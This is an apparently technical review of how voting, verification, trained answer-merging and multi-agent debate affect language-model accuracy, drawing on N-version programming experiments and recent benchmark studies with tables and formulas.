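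Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this assumption in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

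Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed an input if any of its 241 outputs differed. Six of the 27 never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

At those failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33. Similar training at one university could not explain these joint failures, because one Virginia program and one California program failed together on 325 inputs, although their separate failure rates predicted about two.

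Some of the shared failures came from shared mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which corresponds to accuracy varying by question in language models.

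Voting still helped in their experiment. A trio of programs picked at random from the 27 has at least two members fail on about 37 inputs per million, while a single program fails on about 702 on average, so majority voting makes the trio about nineteen times more reliable. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed together on only about one input per million. Correlated failures therefore removed most of the benefit expected from voting, but a substantial benefit remained. No input made more than eight programs fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would always have been correct, unlike the most common answer on the 40 harder questions in the example above.

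The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed the experiment. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more generally that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates aircraft need, and that the informal arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

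### Polling models on questions of fact

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, make the strongest recent case against voting by language models. They asked whether extra computing can make models more truthful without an outside check on the answer. They drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures from five open models, ranging from Google's Gemma-3-4B to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They conclude that, across five benchmarks, polling gave no consistent gain over a single sample, even with 25 times the computing.

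Their detailed voting results cover four sets of questions with two possible answers each: 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard expert test; 100 from BoolQ, on general facts; 100 from Com2Sense, on whether a described situation makes sense; and 100 on forecasting events after the models' training data ended. The table shows the average accuracy of one sample, then the accuracy of a vote over 25 samples, both at temperature 1.

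| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27% → 29% | 61% → 61% | not reported | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% → 12% | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% → 9% | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% → 25% | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% → 20% | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 52% → 52% |

Apart from three large falls on Com2Sense, the changes average about a tenth of a point. One reason is that the samples hardly varied. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the winning answer changed in only 2.9% of cases, and in 0.4% for Gemma. If a model almost always gives its usual answer, a vote will rarely return anything different from a single sample.

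The falls on Com2Sense call for more caution, because the way the answers were collected or scored may account for part of them. Three different models fell by almost the same amount, between 23 and 24 points. For a model to average 63% while its vote scores 39%, about ten of its 25 samples must be right on nearly every question the vote gets wrong. With splits that close, a second run would often produce a different winner, yet the winning answer changed between temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

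Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried four other ways of combining the samples. The first three were to keep the answer with the highest stated confidence, to weight each vote by its confidence, and to weight each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The fourth, Surprisingly Popular, comes from research on human crowds and picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. The few who know that it is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong. If 80% say yes but people predict on average that 92% will, "no" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no".

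No rule worked reliably. Weighting by expected popularity raised Gemma's score on BoolQ from 61% to 70% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 74% to 67%. Taking the most confident answer cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on HLE from 12% to 3%. An appendix reports large gains on HLE from Surprisingly Popular, but in the results for individual models it changed accuracy by between −5 and +4 points. This rule needs a minority that knows the truth and knows that others do not, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not find one consistently among models.

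Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes, and the predictions tracked the actual vote shares closely. The models' confidence in their own answers tracked accuracy only weakly. So the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true, and a rule that relies on predicted popularity or confidence tends to reinforce the majority. The researchers suggest using predicted agreement as a warning instead, to decide when a system should look something up or hand the question to a person.

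They also gave the models strings of random characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D, a task with no right answer. Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance, at temperatures of both 0 and 1. This suggests that some agreement between models comes from shared habits rather than shared knowledge, though it does not show how much those habits affect answers to real questions.

The test sets are so small that a true gain of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The 95% interval around each vote's score extends about ten points either side with 100 questions and about fifteen with 35. The HLE questions are also unusual because the exam's creators filtered out those that leading models could already answer. On a yes-or-no question, 10% accuracy is far worse than guessing, so this filtering almost guarantees that many modal answers are wrong.

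### Where the modal answer is usually right

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose factual questions, common-sense judgments and forecasts, which have no convenient check, and they accept that this limits their findings. They say that in mathematics and programming a verifier can filter the samples, so drawing more samples yields more correct answers. They expect polling to work better if models can look things up, have been trained on separate data, or come with a trained verifier.

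But voting also improves accuracy on maths problems without a verifier. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (*Best-of-∞*, 2025) drew at least 80 answers per question from 11 open models on two years of the AIME (a competition for strong high-school students), 500 MATH problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. For GPT-OSS-20B, the model they examined most closely, accuracy kept rising on all four sets as the number of votes grew from ten to a hundred. So the lack of a verifier cannot by itself explain why voting failed on the factual questions.

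The format of the answers probably matters more. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a slip in the algebra can lead to hundreds of different wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all wrong samples agree. Wang and colleagues also got much of their gain from varied written reasoning, whereas Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Their experiment therefore tested voting under unfavorable conditions, although many real questions are similar.

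Voting had a visible limit even on the AIME. With unlimited votes, GPT-OSS-20B would get 90.0% of the 2025 problems right, and the smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B 73.0%. A weighted mix of models reached 93.3%, which is one more of the year's 30 problems than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone. With only five samples from GPT-OSS-20B, a vote scored 85.4%. A perfect judge, who always picked a right answer if the five samples included one, would have scored 91.0%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B would get with unlimited votes.

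Other models can supply some of that judgment. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers per question from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, and had a panel of different models choose among them. On seven benchmarks, the panel beat self-consistency by 0.5 to 20 points. The gain came from differences between the models' errors. The errors they shared set a minimum error rate for the panel, which a simple formula predicted to within about one percentage point on average. Adding more models that make the same errors would not lower that minimum.

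## The view that extra calls are better spent on checking or discussion

A vote can return a wrong answer even though one of the samples was right, as happened on some AIME problems when Komiyama and colleagues took five samples of each. To recover these right answers, some researchers argue for spending calls after the first few samples on checking the answers, or on letting models read each other's reasoning and revise, instead of on more votes. Both methods easily beat a single answer, but they use many more calls, and a plain vote with the same number of calls is harder to beat.

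### Right answers that lose the vote

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the samples is right. If one sample answers a question correctly with probability p, then n samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent sample is correct with probability p = 0.05, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct. Reaching 95% takes 59 samples at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01, or roughly 3/p. But if the model also gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer gets about 3 of the 64 votes and the wrong one about 26, so the vote is practically always wrong. The extra samples are therefore useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer.

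As the number of samples grows, coverage on a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions the model can ever get right, which is higher than the accuracy that majority voting approaches. The difference consists of questions the model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that this difference can be very large. They drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, or about 20 more problems. They tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing the solution: a plain vote, the sample scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.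 The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem.

If a program can check the answers, accuracy equals coverage. SWE-bench Lite measures whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. Running the tests requires no model calls, so here checking does better than voting with the same number of calls.

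These models are now old, and two features of the experiment make coverage look better than it is. The same tests pick the winning fix and grade it, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests. The tests were also imperfect. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave inconsistent results for the same fix. In CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct on 35 of 122 problems.

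Coverage can also rise through lucky guesses. On questions with four choices, sixteen random guesses include the right letter 99% of the time. The tiny model Pythia-160M got 0.27% of MATH problems right with one sample and covered 57% with 10,000, but many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. To check for this in the larger Llama model, Brown and colleagues read 105 of its GSM8K solutions that had correct answers. More than 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a good checker would have had sound solutions to find.

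### When the checker makes mistakes

Most questions have no test suite, so the checker is usually another language model, which can also be wrong. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples on the question above, 50 are right and 400 give the popular wrong answer. The checker accepts 45 of the right ones and 40 of the popular wrong ones, so a vote among the accepted answers narrowly picks the right one. Checking multiplies the ratio of right answers to any given wrong answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. That second ratio is 9 here, just enough to outweigh a wrong answer that was 8 times as common as the right one.

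But a checker doesn't accept all wrong answers equally often. The most common mistake is probably also the most convincing one, especially if the model that made it also does the checking. If the checker accepts that mistake 30% of the time, 120 copies pass and it wins the vote again. Repeating the check helps only up to a point, because averaging many verdicts on one solution is also a vote and returns the checker's usual verdict.

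Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, measured how well a model checked solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems. The checker accepted 86.6% of the right solutions, and 94.0% of the solutions it accepted were right. However, a single answer from their base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, was already right 83.6% of the time. If the solutions it checked were about that good, the checker must have accepted roughly 28% of the wrong ones, so it accepted right solutions about three times as often as wrong ones. When they drew three solutions and let the checker choose, the chosen solution scored 87.0%, about the same as the 86.4% from a vote over five samples. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the chosen solution scored 83.8%, slightly below the 84.2% from a single answer.

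Checking also takes a lot of computation, which comparisons often leave out. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check each solution step by step and end with a yes or no. When they averaged the verdicts of 32 checks per solution, the checker matched the vote's accuracy on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could be twice as long as a solution. At that length, two solutions with 32 checks each take as much computation as a vote over 130 solutions.

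The checker needed 8 times as much computing as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best score by 3.8%. The vote's score levelled off at around 128 solutions, so checking is the better use of computing only beyond that point. The results were similar with other models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. Even when a lot of computing is available, Singhi and colleagues advise increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks.

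### Training a model to merge the answers

A checker that looks at one solution at a time can't compare it with the others. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM, to read eight solutions together and write a final one. AggLM can copy a solution, correct one, or combine parts of several. They started with Qwen3-1.7B and about 40,000 maths problems with known answers, drew 128 solutions to each problem, and split them into sets of eight. They rewarded the model whenever its final answer was right.

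The choice of training examples affected accuracy. A model can earn its reward by copying the most common answer if that answer is nearly always right, but it rarely earns any reward if that answer is always wrong. Zhao and colleagues kept every set in which the most common answer was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. On the 2025 AIME, this mixture gave 50.0% accuracy, compared with 46.7% when they trained on all the sets, 46.1% when they trained only on sets in which the most common answer was wrong, and 44.9% without training.

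They tested the model on two years of the AIME and of the HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament. The table shows accuracy in per cent with eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Vote over eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Highest score from a large reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
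| Merging without training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Merging with training | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight right | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

The reward model had 72 billion parameters, over forty times as many as the model that wrote the solutions, yet choosing by its scores did worse than the vote on three of the four tests. It did better when Qwen3-1.7B answered without long reasoning and was seldom right, reaching 26.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 18.1% for the vote and 30.0% for trained merging. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that learned scorers help more when the samples are weak.

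Merging eight solutions takes nine calls in total, and on three of the four tests it beat a vote over sixteen solutions. The gains were largest when the most common answer had only a few of the eight votes. When it had most of them, merging and voting did about equally well. The merging model was never trained on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, but it still beat the vote there, by about one point on each AIME and by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the two HMMT tests. Each test has only 30 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain, although their direction was the same in every comparison. The call counts do not include training the merging model.

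The accuracy of any method that picks among samples is the product of coverage, which is the share of problems where at least one sample is right, and the chance of picking a right answer when there is one. On the 2025 HMMT, coverage was 44.3% and the vote was right on 26.7% of problems, so it picked a right answer in about 60% of the cases where one existed. For trained merging, the figure is about 72%. More samples raise coverage, and training or a better check raises the chance of picking correctly.

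*MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split for a system that works in rounds. Several agents each propose candidate answers, a central model picks one, and the agents see that choice before proposing again. If coverage is at least p in every round and the central model then picks a right candidate with probability at least q, the chance of a right pick in at least one of R rounds is at least 1 − (1 − pq)^R. With p = 0.8, q = 0.7 and three rounds, this is 91%. But the bound counts a right pick in any round, so the system still needs a way to choose which round's pick to use as the final answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training the central model raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.3% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 62.9% on MATH.

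### Why votes on code gain so little

Yang, Li and colleagues, who measured the GSM8K checker, also studied tasks where voting helps little. Five-sample voting raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.0% on MBPP, a set of 500 short programming tasks, and from 81.8% to 82.3% on 400 function-calling tasks, in which a model has to write a correct request to a software tool.

They attribute the problem to the format of the answers. Two correct programs may use different variable names, loops or library functions, so a vote that compares their text counts them as different answers. If 76% of samples are correct but split evenly among twenty versions, each version gets only 3.8% of the votes, and a wrong program that appears 6% of the time wins. More often, the wrong programs differ from one another too. If five samples produce five different programs, each gets one vote, and picking one at random is no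 better than taking a single sample.

A voter can avoid this problem by comparing the programs' outputs, as in N-version programming, because two differently written programs can produce exactly the same output.

However, another result from Yang, Li and colleagues suggests that split votes are only part of the explanation. When they drew three programs, ran them, and kept one based on the results, accuracy on MBPP rose only to 78.4%. They assume that the MBPP tests settle whether a program is correct. If so, this method succeeds whenever any of the three programs is right, and 78.4% is also the coverage of three samples. If each program had a 76% chance of being right on every task, coverage would have been 98.6%. The three programs must therefore have mostly failed on the same tasks, and no way of counting votes among them could have scored above 78.4%.

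Choosing among three programs raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.8% to 97.0% but Gemini-3.5-Flash only from 93.0% to 93.8%. Because the gain varied so much by model, a developer would have to measure coverage on a given model and task to know whether a check could help.

For code, the evidence favours spending calls on running and fixing programs, because repairing programs helped more than choosing among them. In the full DIANOIA system, three agents with different instructions each write a program, the system runs them, a reviewer explains the failures, and another call writes a final version and tests it, up to three times. This system reached 84.6% on MBPP, while voting levelled off at about 77% beyond fifteen samples, even when it used as many tokens. In 5.5% of the system's correct results, all three first programs had failed.

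Yang, Li and colleagues also report that voting lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 70.0% to 56.7%. They attribute this to problems on which one sample is right less than half the time. But a plurality vote can raise accuracy even on those problems if the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are on the AIME. The drop was four of 30 problems, and Komiyama and colleagues found that accuracy on the AIME rose as they added votes, so the drop is weak evidence that voting does harm on such problems.

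### Debate against a vote with equal calls

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own. After the last round, they vote. Du and colleagues reported gains over a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But three copies over three rounds make nine calls, so a comparison with a single answer doesn't separate the effect of debate from the gain that a vote among nine independent answers would have brought.

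Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, recount that Smit and colleagues in 2024 and Zhang and colleagues in 2025 gave both methods equal budgets, and that debate among copies of one model often failed to beat the vote. They then ran their own comparison on 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, with 100 questions per task. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the control drew nine separate samples and voted. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

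| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on tasks where there was room to improve. It tied with majority voting on three tasks and did worse on CommonsenseQA. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because each agent had to reread the others' reasoning in every round, and took 1.6 times as long.

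Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Ten teams of different models scored 84.6% before any discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing. One likely reason is that an agent that sees three answers can adopt the most common one, which has much the same effect as a vote. Discussion changed 7.6% of individual answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, but nine independent votes improved accuracy just as much.

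A technical fault made debate look worse than it was. The growing transcripts exceeded some models' context windows, so agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Debate seemed to trail the vote by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed the fault, and the difference was 0.06 points afterwards. Other experiments with long debates may contain the same error.

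They also tried to make the agents more varied. Giving each one a personality, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy, and three nearly identical personalities lowered it more than three very different ones. Teams of different models scored about one point lower than plain votes among the same models. With varied personalities, their largest model beat the vote by 4 points on MMLU and 2 on CommonsenseQA, a possible exception that they call an anecdote.

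Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, as many wins and losses cancelled out. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that voting alone explains most of the gains credited to debate. They model debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. In their model, discussion moves individual agents between right and wrong answers without changing average accuracy.

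Some results favour discussion. In tests by Yang, Pang and colleagues, debate beat self-consistency by 83.5% to 80.8% on GSM8K and by 56.3% to 51.3% on MATH, but lost by a point on MMLU. Yang, Li and colleagues tested ReConcile, in which agents hold a round-table discussion, and it scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 86.4% for a vote over five samples. They ran each method in its standard configuration, so the two may not have used the same number of calls. On MBPP, where they varied the budget, ReConcile stayed below 78%. Discussion may help more if the agents know different things. According to Ferreira and colleagues, debate succeeds most clearly in experiments where the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

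### Agents that give way to their peers

Separate samples cannot influence one another before a vote, a safeguard that debate gives up. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how agents change their answers after seeing those of other agents. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, running teams of ten copies of a single model for three rounds. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with larger ones, and from the hardest science, mathematics and logic subjects in MMLU.

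In one control condition, the ten agents revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's, and then voted. Debate scored lower than this control in all six comparisons. In five of them the gap was between 1.7 and 6 points, and the two gaps for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. In the sixth, Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% on GSM-Hard with debate and 48.3% without it. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Reading peers' answers did not help these models, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not compare debate with a plain vote over thirty fresh samples.

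In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B did better with this irrelevant text (63.2%) than with its peers' reasoning on the actual problem (58.8%).

During debate on the MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Part of this is ordinary agreement, since 81.7% of the agents agreed with each other even when they worked alone. The effect of debate was clearer on GSM-Hard, where agreement rose from 73.0% to 83.5% with debate while accuracy fell slightly. Agents that saw only two peers on GSM-Hard adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, nearly as often as those that saw nine (73.4%).

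Agents also tended to follow the peer that claimed the most confidence. Stated confidence was a poor guide, because the models were extremely overconfident in every condition and debate made it even less informative. Bertalanič and Fortuna always listed the most confident peer first, so they could not tell whether agents responded to confidence or to list position. Either way, a wrong answer with a high confidence score had more influence than the others, while a plain vote counts each answer once.

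Ministral-3-8B failed in a different way on GSM-Hard, where debate seems to have confused the agents more than it persuaded them. Agents that had the right answer dropped it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses, and the team's agreement went down. At least one agent had the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team returned it in only 20.7%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna call some of the exchanges constructive because agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the rates were 18.9% and 12.9%. But if about 60% of the answers are right, 12.9% of those and 18.9% of the other 40% both come to nearly 8% of all answers, so the gains and losses cancel out, as Choi and colleagues' model predicts.

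Debate could still justify its extra calls if it corrected the answers that a vote gets wrong. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) examined questions on which most agents started with a wrong answer. With the model Qwen3-8B, all three debate methods it tested scored below 10% on economics questions of this kind. Ferreira and colleagues found much more recovery. Copies of one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities, and mixed teams overturned 63.7%. Their figures include majorities that were wrong by chance. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-choice question, three samples still produce a wrong majority in 35% of cases, and a vote over nine lowers that to 27% without any discussion.

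## Whether more votes help or hurt on hard questions

Whether checking or discussion is worth the extra calls depends on how often a plain vote picks a wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, with diminishing returns after about forty. The earlier example of a model that did well on 60 questions and badly on 40 shows how average accuracy can instead fall as samples are added. Experiments can settle whether more votes help by measuring how often a model's most common answer is wrong, and whether that depends on how hard the questions are.

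### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied two simple systems in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. Vote calls a model K times and returns the most common answer. Filter-Vote asks the model to check each of its answers for problems and mark it correct or wrong, then votes among the answers marked correct. If no answer is marked correct, it votes among all of them.

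One study collected 400 answers per question from GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice sets. It simulated a system with K calls by drawing K of the stored answers at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On one of these sets, AVERITEC, which contains 500 claims to check, the accuracy of both Vote and Filter-Vote rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On a set of high-school physics questions, Vote's accuracy also rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote's fell and then rose.

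To explain these curves, Chen and colleagues call a question easy if an unlimited number of calls would give the right answer, and hard if it would give a wrong one. For Vote, a question is hard when the most common answer is wrong. On one hard AVERITEC question, a single call gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. With more calls, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones.

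By this definition, difficulty determines whether more votes help, but only because the definition guarantees it. Whether a question is hard depends on the model and the prompt, and finding out requires many samples and the correct answer. Difficulty in this sense may not match how hard students find the question or how hard it looks.

The useful part of their analysis concerns mixtures. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, and one call gets them right with probability p₁, which is above one half. On the rest, one call is right with probability p₂, which is below one half. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes the overall accuracy by an amount proportional to

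α × [p₁(1 − p₁)]^m × (2p₁ − 1) − (1 − α) × [p₂(1 − p₂)]^m × (1 − 2p₂).

This formula applies the first section's formula for adding two jurors to each group and averages the results. The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, the first bracket is 0.13 and the second is 0.24, so each added pair of votes shrinks the gain by almost half relative to the loss. With these values, if more than about 35% of the questions are easy, adding votes helps at first and hurts later. If p₂ is further from one half than p₁, the losses fade faster, and accuracy can fall before it rises.

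Setting the change to zero gives the best number of calls, up to rounding:

K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the earlier mix of 60 questions at 90% accuracy and 40 at 30%, the formula for K* gives 2.6, and three votes did best in that table. The theorem as printed misclassifies the cases. It predicts that accuracy rises steadily for a half-and-half mix with p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, but accuracy on that mix peaks at four calls in the paper's own simulations. This error doesn't affect the formula for K*.

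In the simulations, the predicted best number of calls, which ranged from 1 to 30, matched the observed one for all 15 mixes that Chen and colleagues tried. But they generated those data from the same two-level model, so the match is weak evidence about real questions. On AVERITEC, they fitted a more flexible curve to the accuracy at six numbers of calls up to 100, and it predicted the accuracy at other numbers well. A developer can do the same only with graded practice questions that resemble the real ones.

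### Sixty-four samples on 198 science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counts the questions that voting harms on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.7, from each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without the long built-in reasoning of newer ones. A question counted as a case of "backfire" if the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples was lower than that of a single sample.

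Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The 95% intervals extend about seven points either side, so even Qwen's rate is probably around half or more. The rates were highest in chemistry, at 67% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and lowest in biology, at 37% and 42%, though there were only 19 biology questions. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

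Both results can hold because the losses are mostly small and the gains are larger. On a four-choice question, voting can lower accuracy by at most 16 points if a single sample is right 16% of the time, but can raise it by 35 points if a single sample is right 65% of the time. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 37 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 63, and a single sample is right 65% of the time on the first group and 16% on the second. A single sample then scores 34.1% on average, and an unlimited vote scores 37%. With these made-up numbers, which come close to Qwen's, voting lowers accuracy on 63% of the questions but raises the average by three points.

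The backfire rate is less informative than it seems. With many samples, voting backfires on almost every question where the most common answer is wrong, except those the model never gets right. The rate is therefore roughly the share of questions the vote gets wrong, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. A model that scores well under half on a test, even with voting, will usually show backfire on most of the questions, but a single sample was likely to be wrong on those too. Someone who has to answer the whole set and doesn't know which questions are hard should still look at average accuracy.

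The average gains are themselves shaky. If individual questions gain 35 points or lose 16, as in the example, the average change over 198 questions is uncertain by more than three points either way. The real changes were more spread out, with losses of up to 47 points and gains of up to 70, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The results on different parts of the test confirm this. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and the other 151 to test them:

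| Model | 47 questions, one sample | 47 questions, 64 votes | 151 questions, one sample | 151 questions, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 53% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 34% | 25% | 30% |

The figures for the smaller group, except Qwen's 42%, are calculated by subtraction from the published averages. All of Qwen's gain came from the 47 questions, and all of Llama's came from the 151. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, because the 47 were easier for both models. Each gain probably came from a handful of questions.

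### The predictions made in advance

Bahuguna fixed four predictions and their thresholds before analysing the 151 questions, and all four came true. This rules out choosing a favourable threshold after seeing the results, but the thresholds were easy to meet. The first prediction was a backfire rate of at least 33%, and the observed rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. Since Qwen had scored only 42% on the first 47 questions, a rate below 33% would have been surprising.

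Two other predictions were that rules for deciding when to vote, discussed below, would each recover at most 10% of what perfect decisions would add over a vote of 64. For the rule based on agreement, the estimates were 0.8% and −1.6%, but the interval for Qwen ran from −89% to 68%. Bahuguna acknowledges that this established less than the word "pass" suggests. The last prediction was that answers with at least 75% agreement among the samples would be right at most 70% of the time. They were right 51% of the time for Qwen and 14% for Llama.

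### Choosing when to vote

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could gain by picking the number of votes for each question. Bahuguna estimated the largest possible gain by using the right answers to choose the best of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 votes for each question. Accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single sample.

That ceiling is too high because the router's best number of votes is chosen and scored on the same samples, so part of the measured gain is luck. When Bahuguna chose the number with one half of the samples and scored it with the other half, over 500 random splits and up to 32 votes, the ceiling fell by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. A further check that included the largest vote put the overestimate at 4 to 5 points. The largest realistic gain over a single sample is about 10 to 12 points for Qwen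 and 11 to 14 for Llama, and plain voting already achieves 3 to 4 of those points.

Getting the rest requires knowing when the modal answer is wrong. In the example where the modal answer is right on 37 questions and wrong on 63, a perfect router would score 47% by voting on the 37 and taking a single sample on the 63. But a method that could identify those 63 questions would be close to a verifier, and could do better on them than taking a random sample.

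Bahuguna tested two rules, called gates, that use only the model's own output. One, the agreement gate, draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and used an average of 40 and 46 samples per question, respectively. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better.

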